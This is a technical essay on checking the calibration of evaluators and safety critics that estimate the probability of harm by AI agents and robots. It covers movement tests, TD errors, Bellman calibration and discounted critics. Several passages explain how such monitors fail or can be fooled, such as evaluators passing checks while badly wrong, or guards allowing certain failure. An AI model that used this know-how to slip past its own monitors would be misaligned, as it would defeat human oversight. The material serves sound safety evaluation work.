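new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

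The odds are p/(1 − p), and the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the signal is if the event will happen than if it won't. A Bayesian has α = β = 1. β is above 1 for an evaluator that overreacts to evidence and below 1 for one that underreacts. An α below 1 represents *base-rate neglect*, in which earlier information fades, and an α above 1 a form of *confirmation bias*, in which the present opinion reinforces itself.

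In one of their examples the present estimate is 0.20. An alarming signal is four times as likely if the event will happen, and a reassuring signal is four times as likely if it won't. The alarming signal arrives 32% of the time, so we can calculate the average next estimate for each error:

| Error | After an alarming signal | After a reassuring signal | Average next estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
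| None | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Over-reaction (β = 2) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Under-reaction (β = ½) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Over-reaction causes upward drift here, even though the evaluator overreacts to good and bad news alike, because a low estimate has much more room to rise than to fall. If a harm estimate drifts upwards, either the starting figure may have been too low, or it may have been right and the evaluator exaggerated each new piece of evidence. Under-reaction causes downward drift.

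The slope on the last revision helps narrow down the cause. A positive slope is typical of smoothing, and under-reaction can produce a smaller one. A negative slope suggests that the evaluator overreacts and then corrects itself. If it gives 0.01 at A and 0.19 at B but correct estimates afterwards, the slope is −0.11. Forgetting also produces a negative slope. The evaluator in the previous section that lost track of which database the agent was using has a slope of −1, because its second revision undoes, on average, all of the first.

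Querying the evaluator again after a step that adds no information can also distinguish the causes. An evaluator that only underreacts to evidence will repeat its estimate, as a coherent one would. The halfway evaluator will keep moving towards its best estimate, and one that neglects base rates will move towards 0.5.

These tests can miss serious errors. A later section describes an evaluator that passes all of them even though every estimate it gives is twice the true probability.

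### Noise in the estimates

A real evaluator, such as a language model that samples its answers at random, may give different numbers for the same state. Suppose each reported estimate is a coherent estimate plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Augenblick and Rabin show that expected movement then exceeds expected uncertainty reduction by twice the noise variance of the earlier estimate, or 2σ².

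Only error in the earlier estimate changes the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction. An error in the later estimate adds σ² to the movement, but it also makes that estimate look more certain on average, which adds σ² to the reduction, so the two effects cancel. An error in the earlier estimate also adds σ² to the movement, but it makes the starting point look more certain on average, which subtracts σ² from the reduction. Brown and Chan use this asymmetry. To make each respondent's two sets of answers comparable, they had to fit a curve to one set, and they chose the later one.

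If the evaluator of the database agent has the right estimates but adds or subtracts 0.02 at random, its movement on the first step is 0.0072 instead of 0.0064. The uncertainty reduction is still 0.0064, so the ratio is 1.125 and the evaluator appears to overreact.

Noise also distorts the regressions. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so the revision has a spurious negative relationship with the estimate before it. At the start state, where the correct estimate is always 0.10, all the variation is noise and the slope is −1. At A and B most of the variation is real, and the slope is only about −0.06. Noise biases the slope on the previous revision downwards in the same way, so it can hide smoothing.

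If the evaluator takes little compute to run, the tester can solve this problem by collecting two independent estimates at each state and using one in f and the other in the revision. For the movement test, the tester averages (2p − 1)(q − p′), where p and q are the two estimates at the earlier state and p′ is an estimate at the later one. The errors in p and q are unrelated, so they no longer create a bias. The tester can also estimate the bias and subtract it, since the mean squared difference between two estimates at the same state is 2σ².

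Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, extend the movement test to probabilities inferred from the prices of stock-index options. These prices contain trading noise, so Augenblick and Lazarus estimate the variance of that noise from prices within the day and remove its effect before testing.

Noise doesn't always explain a poor result. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that errors would need a standard deviation of 0.13 at an estimate of 0.5 to account for the ratio of 1.20 in the geopolitical forecasts, and they consider errors that large implausible. They also argue that random fluctuation in a person's actual beliefs is itself a departure from Bayesian updating. The same is true of an AI monitor that halts runs when its estimate passes a limit. A random error of 0.02 can determine whether the monitor halts a run, so the operator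 should care about the noise even if the tester removes it.

Rounding causes a different problem. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, its effect was usually small and could be in either direction, but their forecasts started at 0.5. If the evaluator of the database agent rounds to the nearest 0.05, it gives 0 at A, then either 0 at A1 or 0.05 at A2. The estimate can rise from 0 but can't fall, so rounding alone causes upward drift at A.

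### Dependent steps and repeated tests

The estimates in one run share a single outcome. Their successive revisions are uncorrelated if the estimates are coherent, but they can still depend on each other. A large number of revisions can therefore give a false sense of precision.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the danger with a politician who wins the election unless he makes a gaffe, which could happen on any day. Harm can work the same way. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.10 at the start of a run, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, and the evaluator can see at once whether harm has occurred. In a safe run, the estimate falls slightly at every step. If a tester has five runs, there is a 59% chance that all of them are safe. The data then consist of 5,000 small downward revisions, and an ordinary test of the mean will reject a coherent evaluator with very high confidence. The balancing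 upward jumps are missing, this time by chance and not because the tester dropped the harmed runs.

To avoid such mistakes, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. They chose this threshold after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of revisions, but it still fails in some extreme cases. The five safe runs have a total movement of only about 0.00005.

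Estimates from different evaluators or different runs can also depend on each other. If ten evaluators watch the same run and the agent deletes a table, all ten estimates will jump together, but the tester has learned about only one event. Several runs of the same task may also share a flaw that none of the evaluators expected. For the geopolitical forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin calculated standard errors that allow for correlation within each forecaster and within each event. With AI agents, a tester can group the data by run and by task, or resample whole tasks instead of single steps.

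Testing many choices of f also makes a false alarm more likely. A tester might try the present estimate, several earlier revisions and a dozen features of the log. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here, keeps the overall chance below 5%. Alternatively, the tester can search for patterns in half of the tasks and then test only the most promising ones on the other half.

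### Power

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an error that is really there. Augenblick and Rabin measured it with simulated beliefs that started at 0.5 and received 100 signals each. The figures below are for 100 such sequences:

| Error | Movement test | Regression on last revision | Mean revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Over-reaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
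| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Starting belief of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test is clearly the best of the three at detecting errors in updating, while the mean revision is best at detecting a wrong starting belief. With only ten sequences, the movement test detected the first three errors at most 13% of the time.

This ranking need not hold for harm estimates, which start near zero. For the halfway evaluator, a standard approximation gives the number of runs a tester needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

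| Comparison | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| Second revision regressed on the first | about 26 |
| Estimates at A and B against real outcomes | about 410 |
| Estimates at A and B against synthetic outcomes | about 1,700 |
| Movement against uncertainty reduction, second step | about 2,900 |

The regression does so well because it targets the exact error that this evaluator makes. It also does much better than tests that use real outcomes, which are mostly determined by chance even when the estimates are right. This is the main advantage of outcome-free checks, but the last two rows show that a badly chosen one can need several times as many runs as a test with outcomes.

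All of these tests depend on the estimates moving. For the database agent, the expected movement over a whole run is 0.09. The two steps before the outcome contribute only 0.0064 + 0.0052 = 0.0116, or 13%, and the final link, from the last estimate to the outcome, contributes the rest. A tester would therefore need about 259 runs to reach a total movement of 3 without outcomes, compared with 34 with them.

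Making estimates more often does not increase the expected movement, because the reduction in uncertainty between two points does not depend on how many estimates lie between them. If the evaluator skips A and B and goes straight from the start to the last state, its expected movement is still 0.0116. Extra estimates may help to locate a fault, but only better information increases the expected movement. For a calibrated evaluator, the 13% is also the share of the variation in outcomes that its last estimate explains, so evaluators with little information about the outcome are the hardest to test.

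The test needs more runs when harm is rare. If harm occurs in one run out of 20,000, the expected movement is about 0.00005 per run even with the outcome included, so a total of 3 requires 60,000 runs. A tester without outcomes can use more of that movement when the harm gives more warning. If the estimate typically climbs close to 1 before records are lost, nearly all the movement comes before the final link.

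Some harm gives no warning, as in the previous section's example of ten steps with a 1% chance of harm at each. The total expected movement in that example is about 0.0865. The squared declines in a safe run add up to only about 0.0009, roughly 1% of that, and nearly all the expected movement comes from the sudden jumps in runs where harm occurs. If the loss stays hidden until midnight, the revisions contain nothing to test. The tester can still run the evaluator on simulated tasks that do give warnings. That would show how the evaluator handles evidence, but it would be a weak test of whether its estimate is right when there is none.

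## Temporal-difference errors as a consistency check

Reinforcement learning also compares successive estimates, but mainly to train predictors rather than to test them. At each step, an agent receives a number called a *reward*. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent will collect from there on average if it follows a given policy, and a *value function* gives the value of every state. A program can learn a value function by waiting for the end of each run and comparing its predictions with the total. It can also learn without waiting, by comparing each prediction with the next one.

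### Learning from the next prediction

Methods that adjust each prediction toward the next one had been used since a 1959 checkers program, but nobody had explained why they worked. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results. Sutton's example is a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If his estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a *temporal-difference* (TD) method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers Monday's prediction depending on whether it rained.

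The simplest TD rule moves the estimate for a state a small step towards the estimate for the state that followed it:

new p(s) = p(s) + α × [p(s′) − p(s)]

Here α is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. At the end of the run, the outcome replaces p(s′).

Learning from another estimate can be more accurate than learning from the real outcome, even when that outcome will soon be available. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which one position is known to lose 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes will rate the new position as a winning one, even though the win was luck. A TD method will correctly rate it about as bad as the position it led to. For the same reason, TD learning can get more out of a small number of outcomes.

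TD learning can fail in the same game. If the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one, the TD method is wrong about the new position. This happens because the method treats the bad position as one state, even though it matters how the player got there. Sutton proved that the simplest TD method converges on average to the correct predictions for processes that are sure to end and in which the next state depends only on the present one. The proof assumes a small enough α and predictions that are weighted sums of linearly independent features of the states.

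### The TD error as a revision

The *Bellman equation* states what a correct value function must satisfy under a fixed policy:

V(s) = E[r + V(s′) | s]

The value of a state equals the average of the next reward r plus the value of the next state s′. The TD error is the gap between the two sides on a single step:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

To turn this into a statement about harm, let the reward be zero at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the harm event occurred and 0 if it did not. The total reward is then 1 or 0, so its average is the probability of harm, and V(s) is the harm estimate p(s). This assumes no *discounting*, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. Before the last step r is zero, which leaves

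δ = p(s′) − p(s)

The temporal-difference error here is the revision to the estimated probability of harm from one step to the next. Its average at a given state is the drift, which the Bellman equation requires to be zero. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation and the martingale property are therefore the same condition, provided the average uses the real probabilities of the next states.

The final TD error in a run is the outcome minus the last estimate, so a check that doesn't use the outcome includes every TD error except that one.

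Sutton also points out that the TD errors of a run add up to the error of its first prediction. If the database agent goes to B2 and then loses the customer records, the errors are +0.08, +0.10 and +0.72. They add up to 0.90, the difference between the outcome of 1 and the initial estimate of 0.10.

### Drift, squared error and accuracy

The mean squared TD error is a poor grade for an evaluator because it measures neither drift nor accuracy. The table compares three evaluators at state B, where the true probability of harm is 0.18. One gives the correct estimates, one is the halfway evaluator from the earlier sections, and one gives 0.10 in every state.

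| Evaluator | Estimate at B | Next estimate | Average TD error | Average squared TD error | Error against the true probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.18 | 0.08 or 0.28 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.14 | 0.11 or 0.21 | +0.02 | 0.0029 | −0.04 |
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

The average squared TD error ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. To see why, write m for the average next estimate from state s, and split the revision into two parts:

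p′ − p = (p′ − m) + (m − p)

When we square this and average over the next states, the cross term disappears, because p′ − m averages zero and m − p is fixed. What remains is

E[(p′ − p)² | s] = (m − p)² + Var(p′ | s)

The average squared TD error is the squared drift plus the variance of the next estimate. For the correct evaluator at B, this is 0 + 0.0100, and for the halfway evaluator it is 0.0004 + 0.0025. Only the drift is a fault. The variance comes from new information that arrives before the next estimate, and an evaluator can reduce it by not using that information.

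Including the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Over a whole run, with the final link counted, the expected squared TD errors add up to 0.0900 for the correct evaluator, 0.0900 for the constant one and 0.0834 for the halfway one. The halfway evaluator has the lowest total even though it is the only incoherent one of the three. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, so an evaluator can lower its total by spreading its reaction over several steps. The lowest possible total is 0.0831, reached with estimates of 0.127 at B and 0.203 at B2, where the true probabilities are 0.18 and 0.28.

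TD learning avoids this problem by holding the next estimate fixed while it adjusts the present one. The adjustment then can't change the variance of the next estimate, so the best present estimate is m.

A tester can isolate the drift by observing two independent successors of the same state. If p′₁ and p′₂ are the estimates in those two successors, then

E[(p′₁ − p)(p′₂ − p) | s] = (m − p)²

For the correct evaluator at B, each of the two revisions is +0.10 or −0.10. Their product is +0.01 when they have the same sign and −0.01 when they don't, so it averages zero. For the halfway evaluator, the product is 0.0009 in a quarter of cases, 0.0049 in another quarter and −0.0021 in the remaining half. It averages 0.0004, the square of the evaluator's drift of 0.02.

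In reinforcement learning, the need for a second successor is called the *double sampling* problem. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) explains that this problem long made the Bellman error hard to minimise directly without a simulator. Someone testing an evaluator of AI agents can often avoid it. If the agent works in a sandbox, the tester can save the sandbox's state and let the agent continue from it twice. An ordinary log has only one continuation of each state. Asking the evaluator twice about the same log does not help, because that reveals noise in the evaluator rather than variance in what the agent and its environment do next.

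### Why a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Suppose the tester has solved this problem and knows the drift at every state exactly. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the *Bellman error*, usually with the opposite sign. It still doesn't tell the tester how accurate the estimates are, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed with a short piece of algebra. Without discounting, their result for harm estimates is

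drift at s = average error at the next states − error at s

For example, the halfway evaluator's error is −0.04 at B. At the next states it is +0.03 or −0.07, an average of −0.02, so the drift is −0.02 − (−0.04) = +0.02. If the errors before and after a step are the same, they cancel, so an evaluator that is 0.05 too high in every state has no drift until the outcome arrives.

The errors cancel almost as well with discounting. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, each reward counts for 99% as much as one a step earlier. A value function that is too high by 1 at every state has a Bellman error of 0.01. A value function that is too high or too low by 1, at random, at each state is equally inaccurate, but its average Bellman error is about 1.

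Consistency checks are even less reliable when data are missing. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy can reach a state that the data don't cover, some value function has zero Bellman error on all the data and is still wrong by a chosen amount. The estimate for the missing state can take whatever value makes the other estimates look consistent. A check that doesn't use outcomes always has this kind of gap between the last estimate and the outcome.

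Fujimoto and colleagues then looked for these problems in practice. They trained value functions for expert policies on five simulated robots, which included a hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so each state had only one successor under the policy and the double sampling problem could not arise. One training method, *Bellman residual minimisation*, adjusts both the present and the next estimate to bring them together. Another, *fitted Q-evaluation*, adjusts only the present estimate, as TD learning does. For the humanoid, the results on test data were:

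| Source of the data | Training method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, relative to the average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy itself | Bellman residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| The policy itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| A very noisy version of the policy | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| A very noisy version of the policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

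With the noisy data, Bellman residual minimisation reached a much lower Bellman error than before, but its value error became about ten times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation's Bellman error was thousands of times higher, yet its value estimates were far more accurate. These results for the humanoid are among the more extreme, but fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

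The Bellman error can still be useful. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared value functions trained by the same method, using data from the policy itself, the Bellman error and the value error were strongly correlated. They suggest that such functions tend to be biased in similar ways. A developer might use the Bellman error to follow one evaluator's progress during training, but shouldn't use it to choose between evaluators of different kinds.

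### Grouping states by their estimates

Checking the drift at every state is usually impossible, because most states of a complicated process occur only once. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) instead propose grouping states by their estimates. A value function is *Bellman calibrated* if the TD errors average zero among all states with the same estimate. For harm estimates before the last step, this means that among all states that received an estimate of 0.2, for example, the next estimates average 0.2. Wilkinson and Ferro's synthetic outcomes can test the same condition.

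Requiring drift to average zero across states with the same estimate is weaker than requiring zero drift at every state. Consider an evaluator that cannot see which database the agent is using until the last state. It gives 0.10 at both A and B, and correct estimates afterwards. The drift is −0.08 at A and +0.08 at B. Because both states have the same estimate, their drifts are averaged together, giving zero, and the evaluator passes. This seems right, because its estimates are calibrated and it only lacks information.

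Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error of a value function is at most a constant times the sum of its Bellman calibration error and the error that would remain after replacing each estimate with the best possible number for the states that share it. Relabelling the estimates can remove the calibration error, but it can't recover information that the estimates have lost. The constant grows without limit as discounting disappears, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an undiscounted harm estimate.

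Grouping also avoids the double sampling problem. To estimate the squared calibration error, van der Laan and Kallus multiply each case's TD error by the average TD error predicted from other cases with similar estimates. Those other cases replace the second successor, so the tester doesn't have to rerun anything.

Their method for repairing a value function replaces each estimate with the average target for its group, then recomputes the targets and repeats. They tried a version of it on value functions for eleven policies of a simulated hopping robot. The calibration error fell by 23%, but the mean squared Bellman error changed by no more than 1%, and the error in the predicted overall performance of the policies fell by only about 2%. The repaired estimates were more consistent but hardly more accurate. In simpler simulations, where they deliberately stopped the original training too early,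 the same kind of repair cut the mean squared error against the true values by about 20%.

The full method uses rewards, and for a harm estimate the only relevant reward is the outcome. A tester can leave out the last step, which compares the final estimate with the outcome, and still measure calibration between successive estimates. But corrections based on those measurements alone would not be tied to the real frequency of harm.

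### TD training on robot failures

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use TD learning to train an evaluator that predicts whether a robot will complete its task. They grade it with the *sequential Brier score*, which is the ordinary Brier score computed separately at each time t. Here h_t is the history of the run up to time t, f(h_t) is the estimated probability of success, and Y is 1 if the robot eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success after some history is q, the expected score for that history splits, as before, into (f − q)² and q(1 − q). The evaluator can't change the second part, so the best estimate is f = q. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, q is also the value of that history under the robot's policy. The value function therefore has the lowest sequential Brier score, so methods for learning value functions can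 also produce calibrated evaluators.

The training method minimises the following sum for each run, whose last step is T:

Σ (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − Y)²

The sum covers every step before the last. The function f⁻ is a copy of the evaluator, frozen between occasional updates, which keeps the next estimate fixed while training adjusts the current one. The final term contains the outcome, so every training run needs a label for success or failure. Without the final term, an evaluator that always answered 0.5 would have a perfect score.

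The usual alternative is to train the evaluator to predict the final label at every step, using a *cross-entropy* penalty. Both methods would produce the same probabilities with unlimited data and a flexible enough evaluator, so any difference between them comes from how they use limited data.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared the two on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One benchmark has ten long simulated tasks, with 500 runs per model. The others use recorded runs of real robot arms, 532 from a WidowX arm and 780 from a Franka arm. The evaluators were recurrent neural networks, which process a run step by step. Some used the internal activations of the robot's model, and others used only the probabilities the model gave to possible actions. The table shows the evaluators' Brier scores (lower is better) on tasks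 that were not in the training data, averaged over 21 ways of dividing the tasks.

| Robot model and benchmark | Activations, cross-entropy | Activations, TD | Probabilities, cross-entropy | Probabilities, TD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
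| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| π0, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |

TD training gave the better score in ten of the eleven comparisons. The scores varied a good deal with the choice of tasks, and the standard deviation was often as large as the improvement, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single row. An evaluator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than three of the cross-entropy results.

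The results are less clear for informativeness, measured by how often the evaluator ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one. For the networks that used activations, TD training raised this figure from 65% to 83% for π0 and from 57% to 68% on the Franka arm, but lowered it from 69% to 65% for OpenVLA in simulation and from 68% to 64% for UniVLA. For a simpler network without memory of earlier steps, TD training improved the Brier score on five of the six benchmarks but worsened the ranking on all six, so the gain probably came from calibration. The comparison is not exact, because the ranking used the highest estimate so far in each run.

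Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also tested training with fewer failed runs. With all the failed runs in the training data, one evaluator had a Brier score of 0.097 and ranked 83% of pairs correctly. With 30% of the failed runs, its Brier score was still 0.100, but it ranked only 77% of pairs correctly. With 10%, the figures were 0.135 and 59%. Serious harm by an AI agent would normally be much rarer than a robot dropping a mug, so this may be the most important result for anyone who wants to train a harm evaluator this way.

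### Checking on held-out runs

Small TD errors on the training runs are weak evidence that a TD-trained evaluator is coherent, because training has already reduced those errors. In the worst case, the evaluator has memorised the runs. Long histories are nearly always unique, so a large network can learn to recognise each run from its first few steps, then output 1 throughout the runs that ended in harm and 0 throughout the rest. All its TD errors on the training data are then zero, including those at the final link, even though it has learned nothing about what makes a run dangerous.

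The remedy is to compute the revisions on runs that were not used in training. The tester should hold back whole runs, because neighbouring states of one run are almost identical and share the same outcome. If half the steps of a run are in the training data, an evaluator that memorises them will do well on the other half too. Holding back whole tasks, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did, is better still, but even that may not be enough if the evaluator will be used in a different setting. When they applied an evaluator trained on OpenVLA's simulated runs to the same model on the WidowX arm, its Brier score was 0.413, compared with 0.192 for one trained on that arm. It ranked only 54% of pairs correctly, close to chance.

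The held-out runs must also come from the policy whose risk the evaluator is supposed to estimate. In the humanoid experiment, both the training and the test data came from a noisier policy than the one being evaluated. The Bellman error on the test data was 0.07, which did not reveal the value error of 63%.

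## Learned safety critics and the Bellman equation for failure probability

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability of future failure, usually from a state and an action the agent might take there. Robotics researchers use safety critics to keep a robot from falling over or dropping things while it learns. Most learn from TD errors, but common design choices, such as discounting, can keep their estimates from being true probabilities of failure.

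### From logged steps to blocked actions

Write Q(s, a) for the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. If s is already a failure, Q(s, a) = 1. Otherwise

Q(s, a) = E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. The average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π might choose in s is the harm estimate p(s). Suppose the agent in the database example decides for itself whether to work on the copy or the live database. Then Q(Start, copy) is 0.02 and Q(Start, live) is 0.18. The policy picks each half the time, which gives the usual 0.10.

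To train a critic, a developer needs a log of single steps, each recording the state, the action, the next state and whether the agent had failed. TD learning then moves Q(s, a) towards 1 if the agent had failed, and otherwise towards the critic's estimate for the next state and action. The estimates rise first for the states just before a failure, then for earlier ones.

A guard can then block every action whose estimate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.15, it would keep the database agent off the live database. (It would also change the policy whose risk the critic estimates, which is the subject of the next section.)

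Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues tested this design in three simulations in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). The agent first learned the critic while practising an easier version of its task, where failures did not matter. It then learned the harder version while the critic blocked risky actions. An agent that had to get past two lava pits fell in 1% of the time. A four-legged robot that progressed from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as one without a critic. A robotic hand that had to turn a cube dropped it least often with the critic, although an unconstrained learner turned it better.

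The limit also worked as intended. With a limit of 0.05, the agent near the lava took the long way round, and with a limit of 0.20 it went straight between the pits.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent tries in the harder task will respect the limit. The proof needs four assumptions. The most important is that the critic already gives the correct value for every state and action the agent experiences, which is what someone testing the critic would want to find out. The others are that practice covered everything the agent will later meet, that a safe action always exists, and that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit. They make these assumptions only for the proof, not for the experiments.

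### Discounting

The recursion that Srinivasan and colleagues use for training includes a discount γ, a number slightly below 1:

Q(s, a) = γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

This is still a common choice. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a critic with the same recursion as a baseline. The discount limits how far back a failure can affect earlier estimates, but the result is no longer the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, certain failure 100 steps away has a value of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 300 steps the value is 0.049, so a guard with a limit of 0.05 would allow an action that makes failure certain.

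Discounting can put two risks in the wrong order. Certain failure 150 steps away has a value of 0.22, while a 30% chance of failure at the next step, with no danger afterwards, has a value of 0.30. A guard that selects the option with the lower value will therefore select certain failure over a 30% chance of failure.

A discounted value is the exact probability that the agent fails before a random deadline. With γ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of being cut short at every step, so the deadline is always 100 steps away on average. As with any moving deadline, the martingale property no longer applies. Before a failure, the average next value is V(s)/γ, so even a correct critic's estimates rise on average by about 1% of their value at every step. A tester who knows the discount can remove this drift by multiplying the estimate at step t by γ^t, provided that failed runs stay in the data with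 a value of 1 at the moment of failure.

Developers have a good reason to discount when a task has no deadline. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step will certainly fall sooner or later, so the undiscounted probability is 1 in every state and can't tell a good state from a bad one. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, propose a different solution. Over a long period, they show, the probability of surviving t steps from state s is approximately

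c × φ(s) × λ^t

Here λ is the share of surviving runs that survive one more step, once the runs have gone on for a long time. It describes the policy as a whole. If the function φ is twice as large in one state as in another, a run from the first state is about twice as likely to survive for a long time. The method learns λ and φ without a discount, but it does not learn the constant c, so its output still isn't the probability of failure by a particular date.

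For a harm event with a fixed deadline, the simplest remedy is to include the number of remaining steps in the state. The critic's value at the deadline is then 1 if harm has occurred and 0 otherwise, and the recursion determines every earlier value without a discount.

### Processes that can loop forever

Discounting also solves a mathematical problem. Suppose a process alternates between two states, X and Y, and never fails. Without a discount, the recursion is

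p(X) = p(Y) and p(Y) = p(X)

The true probability of failure is zero, but 0.5 in both states, or any other constant, also satisfies the equations. With a discount, p(X) = γ × p(Y) = γ² × p(X), so p must be zero in both states. In general, the discounted equations have only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions is d, applying the discounted recursion to both leaves them at most γ × d apart. But applying the recursion doesn't change a solution, so d must be zero.

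The problem does not show up during learning. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) keeps its estimates in a table initialized to 0.5 everywhere, which seems a natural choice when nothing is known. An undiscounted critic initialized this way in the two-state loop would stay at 0.5 forever, because every TD error would be zero.

Now give the loop an exit. From Y, the process returns to X with probability 0.90, finishes safely with probability 0.08 and fails with probability 0.02. A safe finish has a value of 0 and a failure has a value of 1, so

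p(X) = p(Y)

p(Y) = 0.90 × p(X) + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1

The only solution is 0.20, which is also the share of exits that are failures. The solution is unique whenever every run is sure to end and the final values are fixed. If there were two solutions, their difference at any state would equal its average at the next state, and so its average at the end of the run. Both solutions have the same final values, so that average is zero and the solutions are identical.

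Both conditions matter. Suppose the developer fixes the value of a failure at 1 but forgets to fix the value of a safe finish, and the critic assigns it a value v. For any v, the critic satisfies the recursion exactly with p(X) = p(Y) = 0.20 + 0.80 × v. If v is 0.5, it estimates a 60% chance of failure in both states. If v is 1, it estimates a 100% chance of failure in every state.

Developers can also set the final value incorrectly. Training runs usually have a time limit, and a run that reaches it might have failed soon afterwards if it had continued. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Part of its method treats a run with no observed failure as one that survived. That is correct if the harm event only counts when it happens within the time limit. If the event can happen later, a final value of 0 is too low, and the recursion carries the error back to earlier states.

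### Castellano's binary critic

Instead of adding a discount, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study what the undiscounted equation allows. Their critic gives only two values. It gives 0 if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking action a in state s, and 1 if it can't. They assume that each action has a fixed result, so chance plays no part in what happens next. If s is not a failure, the equation is

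b(s, a) = the smallest b(s′, a′) over all actions a′

An action is safe, in other words, if it leads to a state where at least one action is safe.

This equation also has many solutions, but Castellano and colleagues prove that all but one are useful. Each useful solution labels some states safe and the rest unsafe, and an agent that starts in a state labeled safe and takes only actions marked 0 can stay among those states forever without failing. A solution may label a safe state unsafe, but never an unsafe state safe. The exception is the solution that assigns 1 everywhere. It satisfies the equation, since every action then leads to a state with no safe action, but it permits no actions. In the two-state loop, the only binary solutions are 0 and this spurious solution, 1.

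The developers' remedy is to include some actions known to be safe in the critic's training data. In their example, a pendulum must stay above the horizontal, with five possible amounts of torque. They label a small grid of states near the upright position as safe. The program runs ten episodes, uses the equation to find which recorded actions look unsafe, and trains the critic on both sets. It then recomputes the unsafe labels with the new critic and retrains, repeating until the critic's predictions match all its own labels. Without the known-safe examples, the critic tended to collapse into classifying everything as unsafe.

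Castellano and colleagues compared the binary critic with an established critic that uses a discount of 0.9999 and the distance to failure. Over five runs, the binary critic led to fewer failures during training, and the resulting policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic was fully safe only with strict limits, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

The binary value has a serious drawback outside such predictable systems. For a given policy, it is 1 if there is any chance of failure, so a risk of one in a million gets the same value as certain failure.

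### The safest action and the actual policy

A critic that assumes the safest available action answers a different question from the harm estimate. It gives the risk that would remain if the agent did everything right from now on. Suppose both forks in the database example are the agent's own choices, and it still chooses at random:

| State | Harm probability, actual policy | Harm probability, safest choices | Average of the next safest-choice values | Drift of the safest-choice value |
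| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |

At the start, the agent could still go to A and then A1, where harm is impossible, so the safest-choice value is zero. After the agent has chosen the live database, the lowest probability of harm it can achieve is 0.08. On average the safest-choice value rises from 0 to 0.04 to 0.10 over the run, and it is correct at every step.

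The upward drift comes from the agent's choices. The smallest value among several actions can't be larger than their average, so a safest-action critic never drifts downwards, and it drifts upwards whenever the agent may take a less safe action. A critic that assumes the most dangerous action drifts downwards for the same reason. A test of a safest-action critic should start from the value of the action the agent took. The action "live" has a value of 0.08 at the start, the same as B, so this comparison shows no drift.

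The drift can itself be useful because it measures how much avoidable risk the agent adds. At the start, the agent adds 0.04 on average, entirely because it sometimes chooses the live database.

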